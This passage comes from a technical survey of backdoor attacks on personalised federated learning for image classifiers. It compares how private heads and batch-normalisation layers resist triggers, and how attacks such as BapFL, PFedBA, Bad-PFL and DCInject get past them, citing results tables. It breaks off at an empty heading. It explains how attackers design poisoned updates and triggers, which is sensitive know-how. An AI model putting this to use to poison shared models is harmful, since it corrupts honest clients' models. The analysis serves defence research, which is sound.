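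Suppose the backdoor's target label is "truck" and the encoder produces three features. One responds to frogs, one to trucks, and one only to the trigger. The benign client's head uses the frog feature as the frog score and the truck feature as the truck score, and gives the trigger feature zero weight. The attacker trained its own head on triggered images, so that head adds the trigger feature to the truck score.

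| Image | Features (frog, truck, trigger) | Benign head: frog and truck scores | Attacker's head: frog and truck scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog without a trigger | (3, 1, 0) | 3 and 1: frog | 3 and 1: frog |
| Frog whose trigger adds a new feature | (3, 1, 4) | 3 and 1: frog | 3 and 5: truck |
| Frog whose trigger raises the truck feature | (3, 5, 0) | 3 and 5: truck | 3 and 5: truck |

When the trigger adds a new feature, the backdoor works on the attacker's client but doesn't change the benign client's scores. When the trigger instead raises the truck feature, the benign head predicts "truck" even though it has never trained on a triggered image, because it learned to respond to that feature from ordinary pictures of trucks.

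More generally, if a trigger shifts the features by Δ, it changes the target class's score relative to the true class's by

$$(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{true}})\cdot\Delta$$

The prediction flips once this change exceeds the true class's original lead, which is 2 in the example. For the benign head, the change is 0 with the new feature and 4 with the truck feature.

The third premise therefore holds only when the trigger's features are new to the benign head. In real networks, one trigger can activate both new features and features the head already uses. Real heads also start from small random weights rather than zeros, so a new feature will shift the scores slightly, but not consistently towards the attacker's label.

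### Resetting the head

The gradient formula also applies without FedRep. A FedAvg client has a shared head, which may already link the trigger to the target label. According to the formula, training that head further on clean images should leave the link in place, but retraining it from random weights should remove it.

Qin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a defence they call Simple-Tuning. After federated training, each client resets its head to random weights and retrains it for ten passes over its own data, with the rest of the model frozen. For comparison, they also retrained the head without resetting it. The table gives the ASRs on CIFAR-10.

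| Model | Trigger | Before | Head retrained without a reset | Head reset and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, ResNet-18 | BadNet | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| FedAvg, ResNet-18 | Blended | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| FedAvg, small network | BadNet | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| FedAvg, small network | Blended | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |
| Ditto, ResNet-18 | BadNet | 85.1% | 86.2% | 38.9% |
| Ditto, ResNet-18 | Blended | 95.6% | 95.7% | 47.1% |
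| Ditto, small network | BadNet | 71.2% | 72.6% | 5.6% |
| Ditto, small network | Blended | 76.8% | 77.1% | 17.4% |

Retraining without a reset had almost no effect, while the reset lowered the ASR by 57 percentage points on average. This is stronger evidence for the role of the head than a comparison between FedRep and Ditto, because those methods differ in many ways, whereas the two versions here use the same encoder and training images. For the Blended attack on FedAvg's ResNet-18, the 50-point gap between 97.4% and 47.2% must come from the old head's weights.

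The reset lowered clean accuracy only for Ditto on the small network, by about one point. With FedAvg on ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from about 78% to 81%, probably because the new heads suited each client's own mix of classes.

Other planted behaviour may survive retraining less well. Qin and colleagues cite an earlier study of watermarks, which are backdoors that a model's owner plants to prove ownership. In that study, retraining the head removed the watermark even without resetting it first. They suggest this happened because each watermark image had its own random label, whereas a backdoor attack trains the model to give many images the same label.

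### Why 47% remains

A new head trained on clean images can't contain the old link, so the remaining ASR must come from the encoder. In the truck example, the encoder gives many triggered images the features of ordinary trucks, so any head that recognises trucks will mislabel them. This is consistent with FedAvg and Ditto finishing within half a point of each other on ResNet-18 after the reset. Their heads no longer differ in what they learned from the attack, and their encoders seem to contain about the same amount of the backdoor.

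In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that whether the features of triggered images separate from those of the target class depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. They trained ResNet-18 centrally on CIFAR-10 and plotted the features of images with the Blended trigger. The triggered images formed a group clearly apart from the target class when 10% of the training images were poisoned, but were mixed in with it when only 1% were.

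The success of head retraining followed the same pattern. At poisoning rates of 10% and above, retraining the head alone reduced the ASR to below 5% for the BadNet and Blended attacks. At 1%, it left the ASR at 100% for BadNet and 99% for Blended. In the federated experiments by Qin and colleagues, poisoned images made up 0.55% of all training images, so the encoder was probably in the mixed state.

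Min and colleagues then replaced the head with random weights, froze it, and trained only the encoder on clean images, which forced the encoder's features to change. Across four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average ASR fell from 89.9% to 15.1%, whereas it was 90.9% when they retrained only the head. Clean accuracy fell by about three points. They didn't test a reset head on a frozen encoder, which is what Simple-Tuning uses, so their results support this explanation of the 47% only indirectly.

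Their results at high poisoning rates also show a limit of the three-feature example. Retraining the head worked at those rates without a reset, which shouldn't happen if the trigger's features were exactly zero on clean images. Clean images probably activated those features slightly, enough for training to change the weights on them.

In the 2023 experiments, FedRep had an ASR below 20%, lower than Simple-Tuning's for the same trigger, network and attacker, probably because FedRep's heads are private from the first round. In FedAvg, the attacker trains the encoder together with a head that every client shares, so the encoder learns to move triggered images towards features that all clients use for the target label. Resetting the head at the end does not undo this change to the encoder.

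If this is right, Simple-Tuning should change little when clients already use FedRep, because their heads have no link to erase. In the 2025 tests by Fan and colleagues, it lowered LF-Attack's ASR on FedRep only from 12.8% to 12.6%, but it lowered Neurotoxin's from 28.4% to 19.8%. The second drop is larger than expected, though far smaller than those Qin and colleagues measured on FedAvg and Ditto. It may have occurred because some FedRep clients had heads fitted to an older version of the encoder, and retraining updated them.

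### An encoder that suits many heads

Private heads protect less when they resemble one another. With IID data, Neurotoxin's ASR on FedRep reached about 95%, although benign heads never train on triggered images in that setting either. The way an attacker's client trains the encoder helps to explain this. To lower the loss on a triggered image with the target label, training moves the image's features in the direction

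$$w_{\text{target}} - \sum_c p_c\,w_c$$

where all the weights belong to the attacker's own head. The movement is towards whatever that head treats as the target class. If benign heads have similar weights for that class, they'll respond to the same movement.

In the example, the attacker's head has the weights (1, 0, 0) for frogs and (0, 1, 1) for trucks, so the direction is (−1, 1, 1). Suppose the encoder moves the frog's features by 0.8 times this direction, to (2.2, 1.8, 0.8). The attacker's head now scores "truck" at 2.6 and "frog" at 2.2, so the backdoor works on the attacker's own client and there is less pressure to move the features further. The benign head still scores "frog" higher, by 2.2 to 1.8, but its lead has shrunk from 2 to 0.4. An image with a smaller initial lead could have been misclassified as a truck. This may be why even older attacks often raised the ASR on FedRep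 above that of a clean model.

*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which contains the FedPer and FedBN tests described earlier, uses this weakness. It gives two reasons why an attacker's head differs from a benign client's. The clients have different data to begin with, and the attacker increases the difference by training its head on triggered images. The 2024 journal version gives the same explanation.

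Their attack, also called BapFL, reduces both differences. The attacker keeps its own head fitted to clean data, as a benign client would, so that the encoder alone has to produce the backdoor. It also trains the encoder to work with a range of slightly different heads. The attacker needs white-box control to do this.

In the example, a clean head for the attacker would have the same weights as the benign head, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the trigger feature would no longer help the attacker. The encoder could change the prediction from frog to truck only by lowering the frog feature or raising the truck feature, and any change that flipped the attacker's prediction would also flip the benign client's.

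BapFL removes the third premise, that benign heads must learn to link the trigger to the target label. The encoder still learns the trigger, and benign heads still never train on it. But the encoder gives triggered images features that these heads have already learned from clean data to link to the target label.

### How well BapFL works

Ye and colleagues tested the attack mainly on FedPer, with two malicious clients out of 50. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs). The third column is for a version where the attacker keeps its classifier head clean but doesn't vary it. The first three columns of results are for a Dirichlet parameter α of 0.5, and the last two are for the full attack on more and less skewed data.

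| Dataset | Strongest older attack | Clean attacker head only | Full BapFL | Full BapFL, α = 0.1 | Full BapFL, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 37% | 78.5% | 94.2% | 46.8% | Almost 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | About 38% | 71.5% | 80.9% | 35.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | About 23% | 49.3% | 58.9% | 18.3% | 68.3% |

Most of the gain came from keeping the attacker's classifier head clean, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) on MNIST by about 41 points over the strongest older attack. Varying the head added roughly another 16 points. Much of FedPer's resistance to older attacks therefore depended on how those attackers trained their own heads, which any white-box attacker can change.

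The rest of the protection comes from differences in the clients' data, which an attacker can't change. When α was 0.1, most clients had images of only a few classes, and BapFL's ASR dropped to between 18% and 47%. Even these rates may be a serious weakness, because the baseline is probably close to zero instead of 10%. Ye and colleagues report ASRs below 1% for some defended models, so they probably left out images of the target class when measuring ASR.

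A single malicious client was nearly as effective as two, with ASRs of 89.7%, 73.7% and 53.5% on the three datasets, but it took part in every round and so supplied one in five updates. How often malicious clients took part mattered more than how many there were. The attack stayed effective when they took part at least once every eight rounds, but it weakened considerably at once every sixteen unless they also enlarged their updates.

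Simple-Tuning, which resets and retrains the heads, lowered BapFL's ASR on MNIST only from 94.2% to 88.7%. The new heads were trained only on clean images, with the encoder unchanged, so almost the whole backdoor must have been in the encoder. The same procedure halved the ASR of the strongest older attack, from 37% to 18%.

These results probably apply to FedRep too, since benign clients train their heads only on clean data in both methods, but the evidence is mixed. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each client kept only the last of its network's four layers private, as in FedRep. The CIFAR-10 clients kept more layers private, which should make an attack harder.

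Fan and colleagues later tested BapFL on FedRep itself, on CIFAR-10, and measured an ASR of 22.8% after Simple-Tuning. They give no figure for the attack without a defence, so it isn't clear whether the reset stopped it or whether it was weak from the start. Their malicious clients also supplied about 10% of the updates, compared with 40% in the main tests of 2023. (Multi-Krum stopped the original BapFL on MNIST, though not a modified version.)

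Newer evidence from outside image classification is less favourable to private heads. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, trained a network on simulated sensor readings to predict how long an engine will last and what fault it has. Their trigger, a pattern of sensor values that hides a failure, had an ASR of 94.9% under ordinary averaging. They found that FedRep's private heads alone did not protect honest clients, because the poison acted on the shared encoder.

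This result is from a federation of only four clients with 50 engines each, so one malicious client supplies about a quarter of the average. The clients' heads may also have been unusually alike. All four clients had engines with worn compressors, and two also had engines with fan faults, so every head had to learn the signs of compressor wear. A trigger that hides those signs would affect all the heads in much the same way.

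## What local batch-normalisation layers add

FedRep resists most older attacks because each client's head stays private. FedBN shares the head and keeps only the batch normalisation (BN) layers on the client, so a private head can't explain its results. If FedBN stops a backdoor, the BN layers must weaken the trigger's signal before it reaches the head.

### One filter on two clients

Without the small constant ε, the BN formula for a filter's output $z$ is

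$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Many networks then apply ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose a trigger raises the output of one shared filter to 3, and two benign clients have different BN values for that filter:

| Client | γ | β | μ | σ | After BN | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |

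The next layer receives the full trigger signal on client A and none of it on client B, even though both clients use the shared weights.

Client B would not be fully protected if the trigger raised the filter's output above 5, because BN would then return a positive number and let some of the signal through. A backdoor can also use many filters at once, and a client's BN values may suppress only some of them.

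Qin and colleagues proposed in 2023 that clients with different data end up with different BN layers, so a trigger that activates certain neurons on the attacker's client fails to activate them on other clients. They tested this idea in two ways, both with the Blended trigger on CIFAR-10.

### When clients have similar data

If differences between clients' data cause FedBN's protection, it should weaken when every client has similar data. Qin and colleagues compared FedBN on their usual Dirichlet split and on an IID split. The attack success rate (ASR) was higher with IID data on both of their networks, and on ResNet-18 FedBN no longer protected clients at all.

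This is what they predicted, but an IID split changes more than the BN layers. Fan and colleagues point out that a model backdoored on one client's data also fits the other clients' data when the data is IID. Benign updates then change its weights less than they would with non-IID data, so the backdoor lasts longer in the shared layers. The higher ASR could therefore come from a stronger backdoor in the shared weights, more similar BN layers, or both.

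FedRep has no private BN layers, yet its ASR also rose steeply with IID data in the 2025 tests. However, Qin and colleagues single out FedBN as the method whose ASR rose in their own IID tests, which suggests that BN layers contributed to the rise. They don't report how much the clients' BN values differed on either split, so the link between data and BN layers remains an assumption.

CIFAR-10 is also a poor fit for this test because its clients don't have the feature shift that FedBN was designed for. FEMNIST would have been closer to FedBN's intended use, but Qin and colleagues didn't run either of their two BN tests on it.

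### Learned parameters or running statistics

In their other test, Qin and colleagues kept either the learned parameters (γ and β) or the running statistics (μ and σ²) private and let the server average the other pair. They call the two versions Fed-para and Fed-sta.

| Version | Private | Averaged | ASR | Clean accuracy compared with FedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBN | γ, β, μ, σ² | None of the BN values | Below 20% on ResNet-18 | |
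| Fed-para | γ, β | μ, σ² | Lower than FedBN's | Lower on ResNet-18, the same on the small network |
| Fed-sta | μ, σ² | γ, β | Highest of the three, 90% on ResNet-18 | Lower on ResNet-18, by more than Fed-para |

The attack succeeded 90% of the time against Fed-sta, not far below its 97.5% against plain FedAvg. On ResNet-18, keeping only the running statistics private therefore gave almost no protection, while keeping γ and β private was enough even when the statistics were shared. Qin and colleagues suggest that differences in the learned parameters may matter more than differences in the statistics.

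This rules out the simplest version of their explanation, in which any difference between BN layers blocks a trigger. Poisoning changes a client's running statistics, and *BNGuard*, a defence in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025), relies on this. The server groups clients by the running mean and variance of their first BN layer and looks for abnormal models. But such differences may help the server detect an attacker without stopping the trigger from working on another client.

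The BN formula suggests that private running statistics could even help the attacker. Suppose a filter outputs 3 on triggered images and about 0 on clean ones. Half of the attacker's images carry the trigger, as in the 2023 experiments, so μ and σ are both about 1.5 on its client, and a triggered image normalises to (3 − 1.5)/1.5 = 1. A benign client has only clean images, on which the filter's output barely varies, so its μ might be 0 and its σ 0.3. The same triggered image then normalises to (3 − 0)/0.3 = 10. The trigger's signal is ten times as strong on the victim's client as on the attacker's, mainly because the victim's σ is smaller.

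Averaging would reduce this effect in a round where the attacker takes part. With nine such benign clients and one attacker, the averaged μ is 0.15 and the averaged σ² is about 0.31, so the triggered image has a normalised value of about 5. A client with γ = 0.2 and β = −1 would then produce a signal close to 0 instead of 1. This would fit Fed-para's lower ASR, but the attacker took part in only one round in ten, and its statistics would soon drop out of the average. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it explains Fed-sta's failure better than Fed-para's success.

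### What the two tests leave open

The results for Fed-para and Fed-sta are good evidence that private γ and β provide most of FedBN's protection in this setting, but weaker evidence for why they do. They may protect clients because their values differ from client to client as the data does, which is what Qin and colleagues believe. Or they may do so because benign clients fit them only to clean images, so the values never adapt to the trigger, much as a FedRep head never does.

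In the IID test, benign clients still fitted γ and β only to clean images, yet FedBN no longer protected them on ResNet-18. This suggests that training γ and β on clean images is not enough by itself to protect a client, at least when the backdoor in the shared weights is as strong as it was in that test.

On ResNet-18, Qin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.5 for FedBN and 0.1 for FedAvg, so the gap between the two methods may not come from BN layers alone. The higher rate probably isn't a complete defence, because the attack succeeded in both Fed-sta and the IID test, which seem likely to have used FedBN's settings. On CIFAR-10, the small network was trained at a rate of 0.1 under both methods, so its results there don't have this problem.

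Each version was also a separate training run, with its own shared weights and backdoor. A cleaner test would take one trained FedBN model, swap the BN layers of two clients, and measure the ASR again with all other weights fixed. If the attacker's γ and β activated the backdoor and another benign client's didn't, the difference would be due to the BN layers rather than the strength of the backdoor. The tuning test that Fan and colleagues ran comes closest to this. Changing only the BN layers brought the ASR to nearly 100%, but they fitted those layers to triggered images instead of taking them from another client.

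### A conflicting result from 2026

Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026) found in *DCInject* that FedBN gave almost no protection. Their own trigger changes an image's overall brightness component and adds noise, but they also tested BadNet, the plain patch that Qin and colleagues had used. With FedBN, BadNet reached an ASR of 94.9% on CIFAR-10, 92.2% on CIFAR-100, 97.8% on SVHN and 94.8% on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs.

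Ten of their 100 clients were malicious, compared with one in the 2023 study. This could explain why the two studies' results differ, but not why the results differ from those of Fan and colleagues, who also had ten malicious clients. Both teams used ResNet-10, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.1 and 15 local steps per round, and clean accuracy was similar, at about 81%. Yet in the 2025 tests, the two attacks that split a patch between malicious clients had success rates of only 31% and 38% on FedBN.

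The cause may be the poisoned data. Fan and colleagues gave triggered images a weight of 20% in a malicious client's training and found that a higher share raised the ASR. Birhan and colleagues don't state the share they used or the size of their patch. They also trained for 400 rounds instead of 1,000, though it isn't clear why a shorter run would favour the attacker so much. Until someone repeats the experiment and reports these settings, the 2026 figures mainly show that FedBN's protection can disappear even against a simple trigger and with non-IID data.

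The same paper varies the Dirichlet parameter on CIFAR-10, apparently also with FedBN. Its new attack had an ASR of 91% to 97% at every value from 0.1 (very different clients) to 10 (very similar clients). If differences between BN layers blocked this trigger, the ASR should have been clearly lower at 0.1. One version of the attack had its lowest ASR there, but that was still 90.9%, and the other version's 96.9% was not its lowest. A smaller effect would be hard to see with ASRs this close to 100%, so client differences could still matter for weaker attacks.

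### Layer and group normalisation

Many newer networks have no BN layers. Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which calculates a mean and variance from the features of a single example. Group normalisation does the same for groups of channels within one image. Neither keeps running statistics, so a client that kept these layers local, as FedBN does with BN layers, would withhold only γ and β from the server.

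That would make the method partly resemble Fed-para, the most resistant version in the 2023 tests. However, a BN layer applies the same fixed scaling to every image at prediction time, whereas layer and group normalisation calculate theirs from each image, including any trigger, so the results for BN may not carry over to them.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether keeping layer or group normalisation private blocks a backdoor. The nearest work is *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026), which uses the normalisation layers of language models to detect malicious clients. The server compares each client's changes to these layers and excludes the updates that deviate most. With 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, the method predicted text better than six other defences on all three types of model tested.

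Those attackers trained on wrong target words, without a trigger, so the experiment measures general damage rather than backdoors. The method also needs clients to send their normalisation parameters to the server, and *BNGuard* needs them to send their BN statistics. A client that keeps its normalisation layers private may gain some protection from a trigger, but it withholds the values that either defence would use to find the attacker.

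### Why a private head usually protects better

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *BDPFL* that partial sharing may work because it "breaks the connection between triggers and target labels". This describes FedRep well, but FedBN averages all clients' heads, including the attacker's. If the attacker's head learns to connect a trigger feature with the target label, part of that connection enters the head that every client uses.

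In the previous section's frog and truck example, a frog picture scores 3 for frog and 1 for truck, and a shared head that has learned the backdoor adds the trigger feature's value to the truck score. Client A's BN layer passes on a signal of 3, which raises the truck score to 4 and changes the prediction to "truck". Client B's layer passes on nothing, so the prediction stays "frog". But if the filter's output rose above 15, client B's layer would pass on more than 2, and client B would also predict "truck". A FedRep head that gives the trigger feature zero weight would still predict "frog", however strong the feature became.

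A private head can thus ignore a new feature completely, while private BN layers only change its strength. This would explain why FedBN's protection is weaker and varies more. In the 2025 tests on CIFAR-10, FedBN's ASR was higher than FedRep's under all six older attacks and had a range of 32 points, compared with 16 for FedRep.

The role of the shared head in FedBN has only been inferred. A direct test would be to reset the head of a backdoored FedBN model and retrain it on clean images. If the ASR fell sharply, that would show that the shared head had linked the trigger to the target label. Qin and colleagues ran this procedure on FedAvg and Ditto, but not on FedBN.

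Private heads are not always reliable protection either. In Mitra and colleagues' four-client aircraft-engine experiments, FedRep's mean ASR over five runs was 63.3%, about 32 points below FedAvg's. But its standard deviation was 32 points, compared with 8 for FedAvg, because the attack largely succeeded in some runs and largely failed in others.

The ranking also depends on the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the new attack by Fan and colleagues had an ASR of 82.2% against FedBN and 98.0% against FedRep. Its trigger imitates features of the target class, which a private head has already learned to recognise from clean images.

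## Triggers built from features the clients already learn

FedRep's private heads and FedBN's private batch normalisation (BN) layers protect a benign client only if nothing in the client's own data connects the trigger to the target label. Ditto's weaker protection depends on the same condition, because local training on clean images overwrites part of a backdoor only if nothing in those images strengthens it.

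Older attacks fit this assumption. They add small grids and cartoon overlays that don't appear in ordinary photographs. Even a natural trigger can be foreign in this sense, because a trigger is foreign whenever a model doesn't learn its link to the target label from clean data. For example, if the attacker wants cars with racing stripes classified as birds, a benign client may well have pictures of striped cars, but it labels them as cars.

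BapFL got past private heads by changing how the attacker trains. Three other attacks change the trigger itself:

- **PFedBA**, the new attack in *Lurking in the shadows* (2024), uses a trigger that makes the backdoor task resemble the clients' ordinary task.
- **Bad-PFL**, which Fan and colleagues published in 2025, uses features of the target class as the trigger.
- **DCInject**, which Birhan and colleagues published in February 2026, changes the overall brightness of an image and adds noise.

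The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of each on CIFAR-10. All three studies had 10 malicious clients out of 100 and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

| Attack | FedProx | Ditto | pFedMe | FedBN | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFedBA | 98.1% (fine-tuned) | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Bad-PFL | 99.7% (personalised) | 94.1% | Not tested | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| DCInject, two versions | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 93.5% and 96.8% | Not tested |

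FedRep had the lowest ASR in both the 2023 and the 2025 tests of older attacks, but it has no such advantage here.

### PFedBA and the direction of clean training

Whether a backdoor survives on a benign client depends on what clean training does to it. Let $g_{\text{clean}}$ be the gradient of the client's ordinary loss, and $g_{\text{trigger}}$ the gradient of the loss for giving triggered images the target label. A small training step of size η on clean data changes the second loss by approximately

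$$-\eta\; g_{\text{clean}}\cdot g_{\text{trigger}}$$

Suppose η is 0.1 and $g_{\text{clean}}$ is (2, 0). If $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is (0, 2), the two gradients are at right angles and the clean step has no effect on the backdoor, just as clean data did not change the attacker's weight for the foreign trigger in the one-weight model. If $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is (−1, 2), the loss on triggered images rises by 0.2, and clean training gradually erases the backdoor. If $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is (1.8, 0.4), that loss falls by 0.36, so the client strengthens the backdoor by training on its own clean images.

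PFedBA aims for this last case. The attacker adjusts the trigger to make the two gradients as similar as possible. They also favour triggers that already tend to make the current model predict the target label, so the model has to change less to learn the backdoor. The result is a single fixed pattern that works on every image.

*Lurking in the shadows* supports this design with neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how a network learns in terms of its gradients. According to the paper, similar gradients lead to similar decision boundaries, so a poisoned model should end up close to a clean one. This argument motivates the attack but doesn't guarantee that it works, because the attacker can compute gradients only on its own clients' data, and a benign client with different data may train in another direction.

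In practice this made little difference. PFedBA's ASR against the five methods in the table was 93.3% to 98.8% on Fashion-MNIST and at least 99.5% on N-BaIoT, the two datasets with the more skewed split. On CIFAR-100 it was at least 98.9%. Clean accuracy was always within one percentage point of its level without an attack.

FedRep shows the change most clearly. On Fashion-MNIST, the five older attacks had a mean ASR of 22.3% against it, while PFedBA reached 93.3%. Results from the older attacks also suggest that the choice of trigger matters. CerP, which adjusts its trigger slightly, was the most successful of the five against FedRep on three of the four datasets, with an ASR of 73.7% on CIFAR-10. However, CerP also changes how malicious clients train, so its success may not come from the trigger alone.

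The FedBN results are again hard to interpret and are only weak evidence that PFedBA defeats private BN layers, though it may well do so. On CIFAR-10, FedBN's clean accuracy and ASR under PFedBA are identical to those of fine-tuned FedAvg, as they were under most of the older attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, the study used LeNet, which normally has no BN layers. Without them, FedBN would be the same as FedAvg with fine-tuning.

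None of the ten personalised methods in the study kept PFedBA's ASR below 80%. The lowest ASR was 82.7%, on N-BaIoT, for a version of Per-FedAvg, which trains a global model to adapt quickly to each client's data.

### Bad-PFL and the features of the target class

A client with pictures of trucks has to learn what trucks look like, and Bad-PFL exploits this. If "truck" is the target label, the trigger adds faint features that the model treats as signs of a truck. It also adds noise that weakens the evidence for the image's true class. The trigger differs for each image and is barely visible. Malicious clients also train on triggered images, which should make the global model rely more on the truck features.

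In the earlier frog and truck example, the trigger raises the truck feature, which a benign FedRep head already links to the truck label. A Ditto client can also learn this link from its own images, without needing the penalty to transfer it from the global model.

Fan and colleagues argue that the attack should work even on a client with no images of the target class, because the global model will have learned the link between the trigger and that class and can pass it on. This is plausible for Ditto but not for FedRep, which never shares heads, so a head that has never trained on the target class has no other source for the link. Few clients were in this position, though. Of the ten whose data the paper lists for a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, only one lacked a class.

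The attack raised FedRep's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 98.0%, compared with at most 28.4% under the older attacks. The ASR was 98.9% with a vision transformer in place of ResNet-10. With one malicious client instead of ten, it was still 94.0%. This last figure is apparently for FedRep, since FedBN's ASR was only 82.2% with all ten.

### Whether FedBN is now the safest method

On CIFAR-10, FedBN had the lowest ASR under Bad-PFL. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because private BN layers lead clients to learn different features. The attacker builds the trigger from the features of its own clients' models, and those features may overlap less with a benign client's in FedBN than in FedRep, where all clients share the whole encoder.

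FedBN protected some clients fairly well and most of them hardly at all. Half of the clients had an ASR of 90% or more, and a quarter had 96% or more. Since the mean was only 82.2%, the least affected quarter must have averaged between 43% and 59%, assuming that the mean and the quartiles come from the same run and count every client equally. In FedRep, only two clients were below 90%. FedBN's uneven protection fits the idea that protection depends on how much a client's BN layers differ from the attacker's, but the researchers didn't compare the BN layers of the clients with high and low ASRs.

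FedBN's advantage mostly disappears on other datasets:

| Dataset | FedProx | Ditto | FedBN | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 94.1% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| SVHN | 96.9% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 97.4% |

FedBN's ASR was less than one point below FedRep's on CIFAR-100 and the highest of the four on SVHN. Bad-PFL's ASR against FedBN on CIFAR-10 also varied with the network, from 75.2% with the small MobileNetV2 to 90.1% with ResNet-34.

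Birhan and colleagues later ran Bad-PFL against FedBN and measured an ASR of 91.6% on CIFAR-10 (about nine points above the original result), 98.2% on CIFAR-100 and 99.2% on SVHN. These results independently support the claim that Bad-PFL gets past FedBN, but not the claim that FedBN is much safer than the other methods. They didn't repeat the tests on FedProx, Ditto or FedRep.

### Which part of the Bad-PFL trigger does the work

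Fan and colleagues removed each part of the trigger in turn on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | FedBN | FedRep |
|---|---|---|
| Target-class features and noise | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| Target-class features only | 68.6% | 79.3% |
| Noise only | 13.7% | 12.8% |

Without the target-class features, the ASR was only a few points above the 10% to 11% of a model that was never attacked. The noise makes the attack stronger but can't by itself direct predictions to the target label.

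The two methods also respond differently to a weaker trigger. With the target-class features at a quarter of their usual strength and the noise unchanged, the ASR was 54.9% for FedRep but 23.1% for FedBN. At half strength, it was about 79% for both. Private BN layers may weaken a faint signal enough to stop it, but not a somewhat stronger one.

The name "natural features" implies that the trigger contains something real trucks have in common, not just a pattern that fools the model. Fan and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for this. The first is a plot in which the trigger's features overlap with those of real images of the target class. The overlap shows that the model treats the two alike, but it would also do so if the trigger were just a pattern that fools it.

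The second is a retraining experiment. They trained a new network on CIFAR-10, and it classified 80.3% of clean target-class images correctly. When they added the disruptive noise to that class's training images, this accuracy fell to 6.7%. When they added the target-class features as well, it rose to 39.1%. They conclude that the features carry real information about the class.

Another possible explanation is that the noise and the added features could partly cancel out in images of the target class, leaving these training images closer to the originals. In these images, the noise pushes the model away from the target label, while the features push it towards that label. In a separate measurement, Fan and colleagues found that the two changed a pixel in the same direction only about 26% of the time. A fairer test would add the features to images of other classes or to random backgrounds,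 label all of these images as the target class, and check whether the network learns to recognise the real class from them.

### DCInject and the frequency domain

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole picture to fine detail. The zero-frequency part, called the DC component, is the image's average brightness. DCInject removes some of this component, adds random noise to the frequencies and converts the result back into an image. One version also adapts the noise to the image's texture and to what people are likely to notice.

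Birhan and colleagues argue that personalisation can erase a local patch but tends to preserve a change to the statistics of the whole image. This weakens the assumption in a different way from Bad-PFL. Every client trains on darker and brighter images, so the kind of change is familiar, but the attacker still has to supply the link to the target label, because a client doesn't learn from clean data that dark images are trucks.

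In FedBN, the backdoor can come through the shared head. DCInject's ASR against FedBN was 93.5% to 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, over 99% on SVHN and 100% on the GTSRB traffic signs. These results don't show that working in the frequency domain is what defeats FedBN, because BadNet's plain patch reached 94.9% on CIFAR-10, above DCInject's simpler version and only about two points below its adaptive one.

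That two-point lead is also within the variation between experiments. The adaptive version refines its noise in three ways, and when the researchers tested every combination of these refinements, ASRs ranged only from 92.6% to 94.9%. The version with all three had an ASR of 93.9%, compared with 96.8% for what appears to be the same attack in the main test.

The paper's conclusion refers to several personalised methods, but its main comparison covers only FedBN. FedRep would be a more informative test. A private head fitted to clean images is unlikely to associate a change in brightness with the target class, so DCInject might do much worse against FedRep, unless the encoder learned to turn that change into features the head already uses.

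### A backdoor or an adversarial example

Bad-PFL's results raise the question of whether its triggers are true backdoors or adversarial examples. A backdoor trigger works because the attacker altered the model during training, whereas an adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that an unaltered model misclassifies it. Ordinary image classifiers are well known to be vulnerable to such changes.

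A trigger that exploits features every clean model learns might work without any poisoning. Fan and colleagues describe their attack, Bad-PFL, as exploiting "inherent backdoors" in the clients' models. If the attack works without poisoning, it would be an adversarial example built by a participant, and its success would be weak evidence of whether personalisation stops poisoned updates.

In a preprint of the paper, Fan and colleagues reply to part of this objection. They acknowledge that the disruptive noise is technically similar to adversarial noise, but say that adversarial attacks look for a model's weak directions when it is in use, while Bad-PFL aims to backdoor the model during training. The conference version omits this passage.

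The objection is about what causes the high ASR, but the reply describes what the attacker intends and when the attacker acts. The reply also covers only the noise, which had almost no effect alone. Most of the ASR comes from the target-class features, which the attacker finds much like a targeted adversarial example, by searching for small changes that make the model predict a chosen label.

The distinction in timing isn't clear-cut either. Bad-PFL's attacker poisons the training but must also act when the model is in use. It then uses a copy of the model to compute a new trigger for each image, whereas a BadNet attacker only has to stamp the same patch on every image.

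PFedBA is open to a similar objection. *Lurking in the shadows* describes the ideal trigger as one that would already make a model trained on clean data predict the target label, because the attacker then barely has to change the model. At the extreme, such a trigger is an adversarial pattern that needs no backdoor. DCInject is less affected because its trigger isn't fitted to a model. An unpoisoned classifier might make more mistakes on images with altered brightness, but it would be unlikely to give almost all of them the attacker's target label.

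### The missing control

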